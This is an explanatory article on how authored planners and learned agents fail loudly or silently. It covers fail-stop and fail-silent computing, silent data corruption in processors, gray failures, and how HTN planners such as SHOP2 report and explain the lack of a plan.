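# Failing loudly and failing silently in authored and learned agents

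## What does it mean for an agent to fail loudly or silently?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. Every agent meets situations it cannot handle. A failure is *loud* when it comes with a signal that someone can act on, such as an error message, a refusal or a halt. It is *silent* when the agent carries on, or reports success, and nothing signals the fault. The difference matters most to whoever has to step in. A dispatcher can rescue a delivery that stopped with an error, but has no reason to check one that was marked complete.

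An authored agent's behaviour comes from procedures, rules or action descriptions that people write. A learned agent's behaviour comes from a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, that engineers train on data or reward. A common view is that authored agents fail loudly at the limits of their abilities, because they have no instructions for what to do there, and that learned agents fail silently, because a policy always produces an action.

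This view concerns how agents signal failure, so it would hold even if learned systems planned better than written ones, as some already do. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models and classical planners 360 new planning tasks and checked the answers with a validation tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the strongest classical planner solved 234. These scores don't show what a user learns when a system cannot solve a task.

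### One delivery agent, two builds

One example is an agent that runs deliveries for a small parcel depot. The authored version follows an example in *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003), which describes a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, a program that plans by breaking large tasks into small ones. A *task* is an activity to perform, such as transporting package 17. A *method* is a written recipe for splitting a task into subtasks. The method for transporting a package is to send a free truck to it, load it, drive to the destination and return the truck. Each method has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before the agent may use it. Here a truck must be available and the package must have a street address.

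The planner keeps splitting tasks until only *actions* remain, which are steps the agent can carry out directly, such as loading a package or moving a truck from one place to another. Each action has its own preconditions and effects. For example, reserving a truck makes it unavailable to other deliveries. The facts and the actions, with their preconditions and effects, make up the *domain model*, the planner's description of the world. Nau and colleagues compare methods to "standard operating procedures".

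But an authored agent, unlike a lookup table, can do tasks that its authors never listed. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can carry a book to a sofa. If someone asks for the book and a vase, a planner can recombine the same action descriptions, and nobody has to write a procedure for the pair. The authors may therefore not know exactly where the agent's abilities end.

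The learned build has no recipes. Engineers run it through many simulated deliveries and reward the good ones, and training adjusts the policy until its actions score well. Then they freeze the policy and put it on the road. Its *training distribution* is the range of situations in its training examples, such as daylight, dry streets and cardboard boxes, together with how often each occurred. An input that differs from these is *off-distribution*. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery drone as its running example. In one case, engineers train a vision model on daytime images and then fly it at night.

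A package arrives for a houseboat, which has a mooring number but no street. None of the written methods has its preconditions met, so the authored build produces no plan. The learned build always produces a steering command, so the truck sets off and may even reach the quay.

### Partial and total functions

Mathematicians call a function *total* if it returns a value for every input and *partial* if for some inputs it returns none. Write *t* for a task, *s* for the state of the world and *M* for the library of methods. The methods that the agent can use are then

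Applicable(*t*, *s*) = { *m* in *M* : *m* is a recipe for *t*, and the preconditions of *m* hold in *s* }.

For the houseboat, the set of applicable methods is empty. Nau and colleagues' planning procedure returns failure in this case, and does the same when no action applies. (The planner may still go back and try another branch before it gives up on the whole task.) So the library, together with a rule for choosing among applicable methods, is a partial function of task and state.

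A policy, by contrast, is usually written as π : S → A, a function from the set of states to the set of actions, and nothing in this notation stands for "no answer". Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) use it in *Can you trust your Agent?* and point out that plain reinforcement-learning algorithms "return an output, no matter which inputs they receive".

Authored libraries are not always partial, however. A method in SHOP2 may have several clauses that work like an if-then-else, and its author can add a final clause whose precondition always holds, such as one that leaves the package at the nearest post office. This makes the library total for deliveries, so the houseboat no longer produces an empty result. Engineers can also add "call the depot" to the actions available to a policy. The policy is still total, but one of its actions is now a signal, and whether it chooses that action in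 the right situations depends on its training.

### The argument in three premises

The case for authored agents usually takes up no more than a sentence. Spelled out, it needs three premises:

1. Outside its procedures, an authored agent returns nothing.
2. Its applicability boundary lies close to its competence boundary.
3. The empty result reaches someone who can act on it.

The *applicability boundary* separates situations that meet the conditions of at least one written procedure from those that meet none. The *competence boundary* separates situations in which the agent would do the task properly from those in which it would not. The companion claim is that a learned policy lacks all three properties. It returns an action in every situation, so it has no applicability boundary that could lie near its competence boundary, and it never returns an empty result for anyone to receive.

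An authored agent can act only when some method applies, so every situation it handles properly lies within the region where one does. It fails silently in the rest of that region, where a method applies but the delivery still goes wrong. Suppose the handbook never mentions weight limits on bridges. The method for driving across town then applies even to a fully loaded truck and a weak bridge, and the planner returns a plan without reporting a problem. A precondition that is too loose causes silent failures like this one, while one that is too strict makes the agent fail loudly on some deliveries it could have made. For a learned policy, the region of silent failure is everything outside its competence.

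The edge of the training distribution is a poor guide to the policy's own applicability boundary. Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and the policy that finds the quay is an example. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can also predict badly on rare inputs even when the world has not changed since training, because a finite set of examples hardly covered them.

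*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of how to detect changes in a model's incoming data, contains both halves of the argument. It says that one might hope well-designed software would "fire off warnings" at unexpected inputs, whereas machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". It also concedes that ordinary software may misbehave "without alerting anyone to the problem" if nobody catches the error. The paper compares image classifiers with software in general, which is a looser comparison than one between a planner and a policy.

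The claim that learned systems fail silently has more advocates. Haider and colleagues apply it to agents, writing that current reinforcement-learning systems produce action sequences without signalling any uncertainty in situations far from the learning environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)* had already distinguished two requirements for a learned system in a changed environment, that it often perform well and that it detect when it is performing badly. Its example is a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. The paper adds that a learned safeguard, such as a check on whether a route is clear, can fail as silently as the policy it guards. Quartey makes the more guarded claim that learned policies give "weak guarantees about what will happen and why", while explicit structure lets people assess a robot's behaviour "under the assumptions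 of their models". Those assumptions can still be wrong.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are authored agents that choose among plans programmers have written for each goal. In *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions*, Yao, Logan and Thangarajah distinguish three kinds of failure. In a coverage failure, no plan applies to the current goal. In a precondition failure, the agent cannot execute an action because a condition it requires does not hold. In a postcondition failure, the agent acts but does not achieve the intended effect, as when a faulty gripper closes without grasping the object. Common BDI platforms respond to failure by trying another applicable plan, and when none is left, they pass the failure up to the higher-level goal.

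This supports the premise that an authored agent returns nothing outside its procedures. But a footnote excludes failures caused by programmer error. The bridge without a weight limit is such an error, so the exclusion removes much of what could make the two boundaries differ. Such errors do occur in practice. SHOP2's predecessor, SHOP, entered the 2000 planning competition with hand-written domain descriptions, two of which contained mistakes. It returned incorrect solutions to some problems, rather than no solution, and the judges disqualified it from those two domains.

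Whether an empty result reaches anyone depends on what surrounds the agent, and designs also differ in whether the program itself records the failure. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar (2022)* compares two long-established, rule-based architectures for modelling the mind. When Soar has no operator (its unit of action) to select, or too little knowledge to choose or apply one, it creates an explicit impasse and records the type in working memory, where other rules can respond to it. ACT-R does not report in any of its buffers whether it retrieved the knowledge it needed, so its rules have no record of the gap to act on.

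People can miss an error signal even when every component of the program handled it correctly. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs around the clock, and counts a failure as silent when its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. In one incident, hand-written code looked for a registry file in three wrong places, then fell back to a mode without filtering. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line for five days. Wu selected incidents that had a silent phase, so the collection cannot show how common such incidents are, but this one shows that a program can report an error without the report reaching anyone.

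The receiver may also be another program. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools that language-model agents were using, leaving the agents to notice them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when nothing was wrong. Agents noticed loud failures much more often, but they still missed roughly one explicit error in eleven. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans more often, and the two effects together left recovery unchanged.

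### Sudden, signalled, in time

Talk of loud and silent failure often runs three questions together: whether performance drops abruptly or gradually, whether anything raises a signal, and whether the signal comes before the harm. A signal that comes after the harm is a *late* one. It still helps with repairs and with the next delivery. The depot can meet most of the combinations:

| Drop in performance | Signal | At the depot |
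|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Before the harm | No method covers houseboats, and the planner returns failure while the truck is still parked. |
| Abrupt | Late | The truck has already collected frozen food when the agent finds no method for a full parcel locker. |
| Abrupt | None | The city removes a row of lockers. The truck leaves packages where they stood and logs each one as delivered. |
| Gradual | Before the harm | Brakes wear down, and a monitor grounds the truck when its stopping distance passes a limit. |
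| Gradual | None | Brakes wear down, and the controller brakes a little earlier each week until one stop fails. |

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that catastrophic breaks are relatively easy to identify, while automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the failure is beyond control. The worn brakes in the last row are an example. Bainbridge concluded that graceful degradation, often listed among the strengths of human workers, is a poor goal for computers, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The advice is sound where a person has to take over, but an abrupt failure is not necessarily obvious. The missing lockers are an abrupt failure that only the customers would discover.

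The way people build an agent also doesn't determine how quickly it declines. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose actuators slowly wear out until a learned model of its flight becomes dangerously inaccurate. A hand-written model with fixed constants for the same actuators would become outdated at the same pace.

Even authored agents with the same handbook can differ in when a gap in it comes to light. SHOP2 plans the whole sequence of actions before any is carried out, so a missing method for full lockers can come to light at the depot, provided the planner's facts include the full locker. A BDI agent waits to choose a plan for each subgoal until it reaches that subgoal. This lets it adapt to conditions on the road, but the same gap can then surface with the food already aboard. For learned components, Sinha and colleagues treat as an open research question whether a robot can use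 all its sensor data to detect that its decisions will be poor before a failure occurs. Wu's incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70% of cases a person discovered the failure by looking at what the system had produced.

In computing, a *fail-silent* component gives either correct output or none at all, and engineers work to achieve this. A silent failure is nearly the opposite, despite the similar name, because the output is wrong but passes for correct. When the authored build returns nothing for the houseboat, it is behaving as a fail-silent component should. The failure becomes loud only if something downstream detects that no plan has arrived.

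## What do fail-stop, fail-silent and fail-fast mean in computing?

*Fail-stop*, *fail-silent* and *fail-fast* all describe parts that stop instead of producing wrong results, but they differ in whether the rest of the system detects the stop. Engineers who build reliable computers from unreliable parts have long worked on the problem of missing output, where something else has to detect that a part has stopped and take over. A part that goes wrong without stopping passes its errors into everything that uses its output.

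### Three definitions

A fail-stop processor, as Schlichting and Schneider define it in *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects of that failure become visible. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), gives it three properties: it halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage, the *stable storage*, survives the failure and stays readable. Schneider added the last two because another processor usually has to finish the work. If the depot's dispatch computer halts mid-morning, a second computer can take over only if it detects the halt and can read which trucks have left.

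Fail-silent is a weaker guarantee than fail-stop. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) defines a fail-silent node (one computer in a network) as one that checks itself and stops when it detects an internal failure, but doesn't have to report the failure. In lecture notes from UNSW, an Australian university, the only difference is that clients can tell that a fail-stop server has halted but don't know that a fail-silent one has.

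The fail-fast definition requires an explicit failure signal. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied outages at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, and asked that each software module either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". Programmers get this behaviour by writing checks into the module, which routinely tests its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and stops at the first error. Since a module that has already stopped can't signal its failure, other modules may also check for a regular "I am alive" message from it.

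Gray argued for this design because it needs far less redundancy. The mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that a machine built from unreliable components would need 20,000-fold redundancy to run for a century between failures. In von Neumann's design, a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine. If failures stay inside modules, and each module stops when it fails, one spare per module is enough. In Gray's sample of more than 2,000 Tandem systems, fewer than one in a thousand of roughly 50,000 hardware faults interrupted service. Excluding early problems with new products, Gray attributed 42% of outages to administration, such as maintenance and operator mistakes, and 25% to software.

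A defensive check covers only what its programmer thought of checking, as with the weight limit missing from the depot's handbook.

### From crashes to arbitrary failures

Engineers rank failures by how much they allow a faulty part to do. In a *crash*, the part stops responding for good. In an *omission* failure, it skips some responses. In a *timing* failure, it responds too late or too early. In an *arbitrary* or *Byzantine* failure, it may do anything at all, including giving different answers to different recipients. Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, arranges the types as nested sets, which (leaving out one intermediate type) run as follows:

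arbitrary ⊃ timing ⊃ omission ⊃ crash ⊃ fail-stop

Each type is a special case of the one to its left. A crash is the omission of every response from some moment on, and an omitted response is infinitely late. Fail-stop comes last because it is a crash that others can detect.

Byzantine failures can happen without malice. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) describes a car in which a computer sends the brake command slightly outside its specified timing or voltage. The receivers at the four wheels have slightly different tolerances, so the two on the left accept the command and brake while the two on the right reject it, and the car turns.

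The less a designer assumes about how parts fail, the more parts the system needs. According to Kopetz, a system that must survive *k* failures needs *k* + 1 parts if they are fail-silent and 3*k* + 1 if they can fail in any way. Schneider puts the number at 2*k* + 1 for arbitrary failures when recipients can verify who sent each message. For example, if one of two fail-silent parts fails, the other is enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. If answers can be wrong, a disagreement between two computers shows that one is faulty but not which one, and a third computer provides a majority.

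The fourth computer deals with conflicting messages. Suppose three dispatch computers must agree on whether a truck leaves, and the first sends "go" to the second and "stay" to the third. When the other two compare what they received, the third can't tell whether the first sent conflicting messages or the second misreported its own. A fourth computer breaks the tie. A digital signature would also help, because the second could then pass on the signed "go" as proof of what the first sent.

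The designers of SIFT, an aircraft control computer of the 1970s, accepted this drawback. Their paper, *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978), argues that circuits of the time could fail in complex and subtle ways, so the design "makes no assumptions about failure modes" and distinguishes only between failed and working units.

### Building a processor that halts

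Most published protocols for fault-tolerant systems assumed fail-stop processors, Schneider observed, although most real processors were "not even good approximations" of them. Schneider's remedy was to build an approximation out of ordinary machines, which behaves like a fail-stop processor as long as no more than *k* of its components fail:

1. *k* + 1 computers run identical copies of the program, and 2*k* + 1 computers each hold a copy of the stable storage.
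2. Whenever the program writes to storage, every program copy sends its request to every storage copy.
3. Each storage copy checks that it has exactly one request from each program copy and that the requests are identical. If so, it makes the change.
4. If not, it sets a variable called *failed* to true, accepts no further changes and tells the program copies to halt.
5. Any other processor can learn of the halt by reading *failed*.

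To tolerate one failure, two computers run the program and three hold the storage. Two are enough for the program because a disagreement between them reveals a fault. The storage needs three because it must keep giving correct answers after a fault, which requires a majority. No finite amount of hardware can do this perfectly, since enough failures would disable every detector. Schneider also thought the design might be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications. Brasileiro and colleagues later built a cheaper fail-silent node from two off-the-shelf processors that agree on the order of incoming messages and compare outputs.

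In both designs, the comparison triggers the halt, whether or not people wrote the program. The depot could run two copies of its learned policy on the same camera images and stop the truck whenever their steering commands differ. That would catch a faulty chip. It wouldn't catch a policy facing a situation it can't handle, because both copies would give the same bad command. Two copies of the planner would likewise both send the loaded truck over the weak bridge. Comparing identical copies exposes faults in the hardware but not mistakes in the program. Some engineers therefore run several versions of a program written by separate teams, but this is expensive, and separate teams tend to make similar mistakes.

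A detector also has to keep working when the fault it is meant to detect occurs. Kopetz reports on millions of experiments in which engineers deliberately caused faults in components and watched for messages sent at the wrong time. Without a detector, components fell silent about 50 times for every time they didn't. A detector, or guardian, next to the component raised the ratio to about 1,000 to 1. With an independent guardian at the centre of the network, the experimenters had seen only silent failures. Kopetz concluded that designers can't count on a detector that shares a chip with the component it monitors.

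Even a clean halt can be hard to recognise, because a computer that gets no reply from another can't always tell whether the cause is a crash, a slow machine or a slow network. It can tell them apart only if message delays and the other machine's reaction time both have guaranteed limits, since it can then declare a failure once those limits have passed. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) states that reliable crash detection and true fail-stop processors are both impossible in systems without such limits.

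### Assumption coverage

A proof that a system tolerates crashes says nothing about what happens when a part fails in some other way. David Powell, a dependability researcher in Toulouse, proposed in 1992 to measure this gap by the *coverage* of an assumption, the probability that the assumption holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, gives the formula

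Pr(property in the real system) = Pr(property given *X*) × Pr(*X* holds) + ε

where *X* is the assumption. The remainder ε is the chance that the system works even though the assumption is false. Designers can't rely on that luck, so they treat coverage as an upper limit on dependability.

Powell illustrates the effect with computers that fail on average once in five years and have to get through a ten-hour mission. Each then has a probability of about 0.000228 of failing on the way. Take a pair in which either computer can do the job alone, and let *X* be the assumption that any computer that fails does so by crashing. Suppose that 99% of failures really are crashes. Then

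- Pr(*X* holds) = 1 − 2 × 0.000228 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9999954
- Pr(success given *X*) = 1 − 0.000228² ≈ 0.99999995

Their product is about 0.9999954, which means 4.6 lost missions per million. Almost all of the losses come from the 1% of failures that aren't crashes. The same calculation for other designs, counting every violation of the assumption as a lost mission, gives these figures:

| Design | Share of failures that are crashes | Lost missions per million |
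|---|---|---|
| One computer | any | 228 |
| Two computers, assuming crashes | 99% | 4.6 |
| Three computers, assuming crashes | 99% | 6.8 |
| Two computers, assuming crashes | 99.99% | 0.10 |
| Four computers, assuming nothing about how they fail | any | 0.31 |

At 99% coverage, a third computer makes the system less dependable, because it adds another chance of a failure that the design can't handle. The four-computer design doesn't need the assumption but has more parts that can break, and it is more dependable than the pair only when fewer than about 99.94% of failures are crashes. Powell concludes that models that permit more kinds of failure have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability".

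Anyone who relies on an authored agent to return nothing when it can't do a task is making an assumption of this type. The assumption's coverage is the share of the agent's failures that end in an empty result. Measuring it requires collecting or causing failures and counting how many end that way, because the number can't be learned from reading the handbook.

### Seven per cent of Postgres runs

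Researchers at the University of Michigan made such a count in 1998 for Postgres, a large hand-written database system with many internal checks. They ran it on a simulated computer so they could repeat a run exactly, with and without faults, and compare the data left on disk. They used 13 types of fault, ranging from flipped bits in memory to imitations of common programming errors, such as a missing initialisation or a loop that runs once too often. They usually injected five faults per run and, for each type, counted 50 runs in which a fault took effect. They halted Postgres at every warning, even those it would normally print and ignore, to give it the best chance of stopping in time.

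In 46 of the 650 runs, or 7%, wrong data reached the disk before the program halted. Loops that ran too far were the worst type of fault, with 8 violations in 50 runs, while locking errors caused none. Detection typically took longer in the runs that wrote wrong data to disk. Postgres executed a median of 13.8 million instructions after the fault took effect in those runs, compared with 4.3 million across all runs.

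The researchers then used the database's *transactions*, which group changes so that the system can undo an unfinished group. Violations fell to 15 runs, or 2%, about a third of the original number. Transactions keep changes reversible for longer, so Postgres can still undo them when it detects an error late, but they don't make it any better at detecting errors. The percentages come from one program and a chosen mix of faults, so they shouldn't be read as a rate for software in general. Still, without transactions, explicit code full of checks broke the fail-stop assumption in one run out of fourteen.

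Programmers can also write explicit code that skips a problem without triggering any check. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of controlling agents built on language models. One is a workflow written in LangGraph, a framework for laying out an agent's steps as a graph. In 3 of 19 test scenarios, several failures combined in a way the workflow's design did not cover, and it skipped a step without raising an error or logging a warning. The paper's own router searches a graph for a usable path and, if there is none, returns an empty result that goes to a language model for a decision. The comparison was made by the router's designers and favours their system. Still, both systems are explicit code, and only the router's code specifies where to send a "no path" result.

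### Processors that compute wrong answers

Every program, written or learned, runs on a processor that software engineers generally assume to be correct. Designers of large distributed systems often assume only that a hardware error will at least crash the program. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google's data centres that neither assumption holds. Some hardware errors cause *silent data corruption*, in which a program finishes normally but its output is wrong.

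About 5,000 per million chips at Google have manufacturing defects that the factory tests missed, at least ten times what the industry expects. Mitra and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, and they treat their counts as a lower bound because tests don't find every case. At Alibaba, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors over 32 months and found that 361 per million corrupted data silently. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different chips and different tests. Newer generations of chips brought no clear improvement in either fleet.

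One of Alibaba's cases shows how a fault can affect the error detector itself. A storage application kept reporting that user data didn't match its checksum, a short number computed from the data to detect damage. After weeks of debugging, engineers traced these loud but misleading reports to a processor that sometimes miscalculated the checksum. At another company, a machine occasionally miscalculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

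Meta (2025) runs periodic directed tests during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover its whole fleet, so a chip that goes bad just after its test could produce wrong results for weeks. Mitra and colleagues report how defective machines were found among one widely used type of server at Google. Tests before deployment caught 12% of them and later tests another 29%. Monitoring for suspicious events found 49%, and checks that engineers had built into critical software found the remaining 10%.

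The newest detection methods again use replication and comparison. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inserts duplicate instructions into ordinary programs and compares the two results. This can work on a single faulty chip because the defects that escape factory tests tend to be inconsistent, so the same instruction with the same inputs can give a different result moments later, when the state of the surrounding circuits has changed. On a pool of more than 3,000 suspect or known-defective servers, these checks found 39% more defective machines than the original checks in the same test programs. The tool can't detect an instruction that gives the same wrong result every time, because comparing copies doesn't reveal a mistake they share.

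The processors that train language models have the same problem. Zheng, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance found in *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective graphics processors. Some defects caused crashes, but at a correct line of code, because the corruption had happened earlier, and engineers could spend weeks looking for a bug that didn't exist. The team's diagnostic system makes training exactly repeatable, so that normal variation between runs doesn't hide the fault. It then runs the same batch of data on two groups of machines and looks for where the numbers first differ. The system has handled 40 incidents in production.

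### Gray failure

Computers in a cloud data centre routinely check each other's health and remove any that don't reply. In a *gray failure*, the faulty component still replies. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) defines this as a partial failure that some parts of the system can observe and others can't, following Huang and colleagues, who described such failures in 2017. For example, a server with one faulty core may answer every health check while the applications on it run very slowly.

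Wu cites a study that collected 101 reports, later 114, of hardware that slowed down instead of stopping. Some of these failures took hundreds of hours to diagnose. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes related failures in systems that serve language models, where a service returns the standard success code and passes every health check while dropping parts of a conversation or substituting a cheaper model. According to the paper, these faults last because monitoring never flags them, so nobody investigates. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for a further case, in which the faulty output itself looks like evidence that the system is healthy.

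The software engineer Pat Helland argues in *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!* that gray failures undermine fail-fast, the approach that has dominated fault tolerance for over 40 years. In a gray failure, a component may run at less than 1% of its normal speed and delay the rest of the system while still reporting that it is alive. Helland considers this far worse than a crash. Fail-fast systems assume that a machine is dead when it takes too long to answer. That assumption could always be wrong, but it rarely was when a company owned its servers and had a network to itself. Cloud customers share both, so a healthy machine may be slow to answer because of another customer's work. A short time limit therefore causes the system to remove healthy machines, but lengthening it leaves faulty ones in service.

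This argument is about detection and doesn't count against stopping, since a component that really did stop at its first fault would cause none of these problems. Helland suggests depending less on knowing which components are healthy. A web shop can send the same request to several servers and use whichever answer comes first, because a slightly outdated product page does no harm. Other systems need this information to be exact. The Hadoop file system, which spreads large files over many machines, relies on having at most one main server in charge at any time, because two could corrupt the files. Similarly, if a depot's backup dispatch computer takes over while the main one is merely slow, both may send the same truck to different addresses.

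## How does a planner find that it has no applicable method?

An HTN planner has no separate test for the limits of its methods. It searches for a plan and reports failure when it has nothing left to try. For tasks in a fixed order, the procedure that SHOP2 follows comes down to this:

```
find-plan(state, tasks)
  if no tasks are left, return the empty plan
  t = the first task
  if t is an action:
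    if its preconditions do not hold in state, return failure
    rest = find-plan(state after t, remaining tasks)
    if rest is failure, return failure
    return t followed by rest
  for each method for t, and each way to meet its preconditions in state:
    plan = find-plan(state, the method's subtasks + remaining tasks)
    if plan is not failure, return plan
  return failure
```

The planner only simulates actions at this stage, so "state after t" is a prediction. When a choice leads to failure, the loop *backtracks*, trying the next method or another truck that meets the same method's preconditions. The last line returns failure both when no method applied and when several applied but each one failed further down.

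Nau and colleagues note that SHOP2's planning procedure is complete for a large set of problems, which means that if the methods and actions can produce a plan, SHOP2 will produce a correct one. For these problems, if SHOP2 tries every option without finding a plan, its methods and actions provide no way to do the task.

### A parcel for an island

Suppose the depot has two trucks and the use of a small plane. Nau and colleagues give a method for carrying a passenger by air: bring the aircraft to the passenger, board, fly and debark. Nobody wrote an equivalent method for the depot's parcels. Then a parcel arrives addressed to an island that has an airfield but no bridge.

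1. The first task is to transport the parcel. Its only method is transport by truck, which requires a free truck. Both trucks are free.
2. The planner picks truck 1 and replaces the task with the method's steps: reserve the truck, load the parcel, drive to the island, unload, return.
3. In the simulation, reserving and loading succeed.
4. Driving to the island requires a road. The facts contain none, so this branch returns failure.
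5. The planner backtracks, tries truck 2 and fails at the same step.
6. No other truck or method remains, so the last line returns failure for the whole task.

The planner always had an applicable method, because the truck method applied. The handbook was missing a method, but this showed up further down as a blocked drive, so anyone who reads the log will notice the missing road before they think of a missing method.

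If the method itself had included the road requirement, the planner would have failed at step 1. Some planners add such requirements to methods automatically. *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations* (Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2022) describes a planner that copies an action's precondition up to the method unless an earlier step might make it true. If the starting facts rule out every method for the main task, the planner can report that the problem is unsolvable before it starts searching.

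*HTN Problem Spaces* (Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2013) gives a simpler check that ignores the facts. It marks every action, then marks any task that has a method whose subtasks are all marked, and repeats this until nothing changes. A task that never gets marked can't be broken down into actions in any state. The check would catch a method that refers to a "fly" task nobody has written, but it would miss the problem with the island parcel, because the transport task has a truck method and so gets marked.

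Planners also differ in when they check a method's preconditions. SHOP2 checks them in the state just before the method's first action. Under HDDL, the input language of the International Planning Competition's HTN track, a planner may check them earlier, and other actions can change the facts before the method's first action. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) gives the example of a robot that ships an order while maintenance closes and reopens the loading bay. The actions can occur in 30 orders. HDDL accepts all 30, while SHOP2's rule rejects the 11 in which part of the shipment starts while the bay is closed.

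### Five causes of the same empty result

The current version of the planner is SHOP3. According to SIFT's *SHOP3 Manual*, its main function returns a list of plans and the computing time, so a failed search returns an empty list. Fu, Tian and colleagues object in a set of slides that a bare report of "no solution" gives people no clues for tracing the cause. At least five different causes can lead to it:

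| Cause | At the depot | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing method | Nobody wrote the method for air transport. | Write it. |
| Precondition too strict | The air method accepts parcels up to 5 kg, although the plane can carry 20 kg. | Correct the limit. |
| Wrong fact | The plane is in its hangar, but the database lists it as away. | Correct the database. |
| Impossible task | The island has no airfield and no harbour. | Tell the customer. |
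| Search cut off | A plan exists, but the planner reached its time limit first. | Allow more time or improve the search. |

The depot cannot deliver the parcel to the island without an airfield or harbour. It could deliver the parcel in every other row, so an empty result is poor evidence that the task was too hard.

SHOP2 treats any statement it can't prove as false, so a missing fact is easy to mistake for a real obstacle. If nobody has entered the island's airfield in the database, the planner proceeds as if the island had none.

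The settings can also produce an empty list. SHOP3 lets users set a maximum cost and returns no plans if none is within that limit. In one mode, it considers only the plans found at the shallowest level of its search. It then returns nothing if those exceed the limit, even when a deeper plan would have met it.

To find the cause, SIFT recommends tracing the tasks to find the first point where the planner backtracks, then tracing the methods, and finally the individual preconditions. SIFT reports that this finds the vast majority of bugs in SHOP3 domains. For the island parcel, it would lead to the missing road, but someone would still have to think of using the plane. By contrast, *Lab 4*, a set of course instructions from Linköping University, warns students that the graphical plan explorer for JSHOP2, a Java planner of the same family, doesn't work if the planner can't find a plan.

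### Excuses and explanations

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) draw on their work with a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the vision system missed an object on a table, the planner might find no plan. They wrote that detecting that something had gone wrong was "not very hard to do", but they also wanted the robot to tell the user why it had happened.

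They define an *excuse* as a change to the starting facts that would make the task solvable. For example, a robot shut out of the kitchen could report that it would be able to tidy the table if the door were unlocked. In their notation, a planning task is

Π = ⟨Δ, *C*, *s*₀, *s*\*⟩

where Δ is the domain with its actions, *C* the set of objects, *s*₀ the initial state and *s*\* the goal. An excuse replaces *s*₀ with a different state, and may add objects to *C*, so that a plan exists. It may not alter facts that contribute directly to the goal. Otherwise the easiest excuse for any failed delivery would be that the parcel is already there.

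Göbelbecker and colleagues then grade excuses. An *acceptable* excuse contains no unnecessary changes. A *good* excuse is one that no better excuse explains, leaving aside excuses that explain each other in a circle. For example, "the door is locked" is a weak excuse if the robot could unlock the door with a key it doesn't have, because the missing key explains the locked door. A *perfect* excuse is a good one with the lowest total weight, where each kind of fact has a weight for changing it.

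An ordinary planner can find excuses if it is given artificial actions that change a fact or create an object. These actions are allowed only before the first real action, and each has a far higher cost than any real action. A planner that minimises cost will therefore use as few of them as possible, and the ones it uses form the excuse. Finding an excuse is in the same complexity class as planning if there is a reasonable limit on new objects, but without a limit, no algorithm can always tell whether an excuse exists.

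The main test used 17 competition problems, with facts or necessary objects removed in four rounds to produce 68 broken versions. Within a 30-minute limit, a fast search found excuses for 60 of them, mostly in seconds. A slower search that guarantees the lowest cost succeeded on 29. The fast search sometimes proposed more changes than necessary. In one problem its excuse cost 5.0, while the slower search found one that cost 2.0.

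Every fault in this test was a missing fact or object, which an excuse can repair. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledge that the real problem may be a missing action, such as one for unlocking a door, but they leave this case aside because there are far more ways to change the actions than the initial state. For the island parcel, an excuse might be that the delivery would work if there were a road to the island, which is true but doesn't help anyone find the missing method. Excuses work better for the 5 kg limit, because "if the parcel weighed 5 kg" points to the faulty precondition.

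Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, object that an excuse tells people what would make a problem solvable but doesn't give them an intuitive reason why it isn't. Their method has three steps:

1. Ignore some of the facts, and find the simplest version of the problem that still has no solution.
2. Take an even simpler version that does have a solution, and extract its *landmarks*, the conditions that every plan must meet at some point.
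3. Return to the unsolvable version and report the first landmark that the agent can't reach there.

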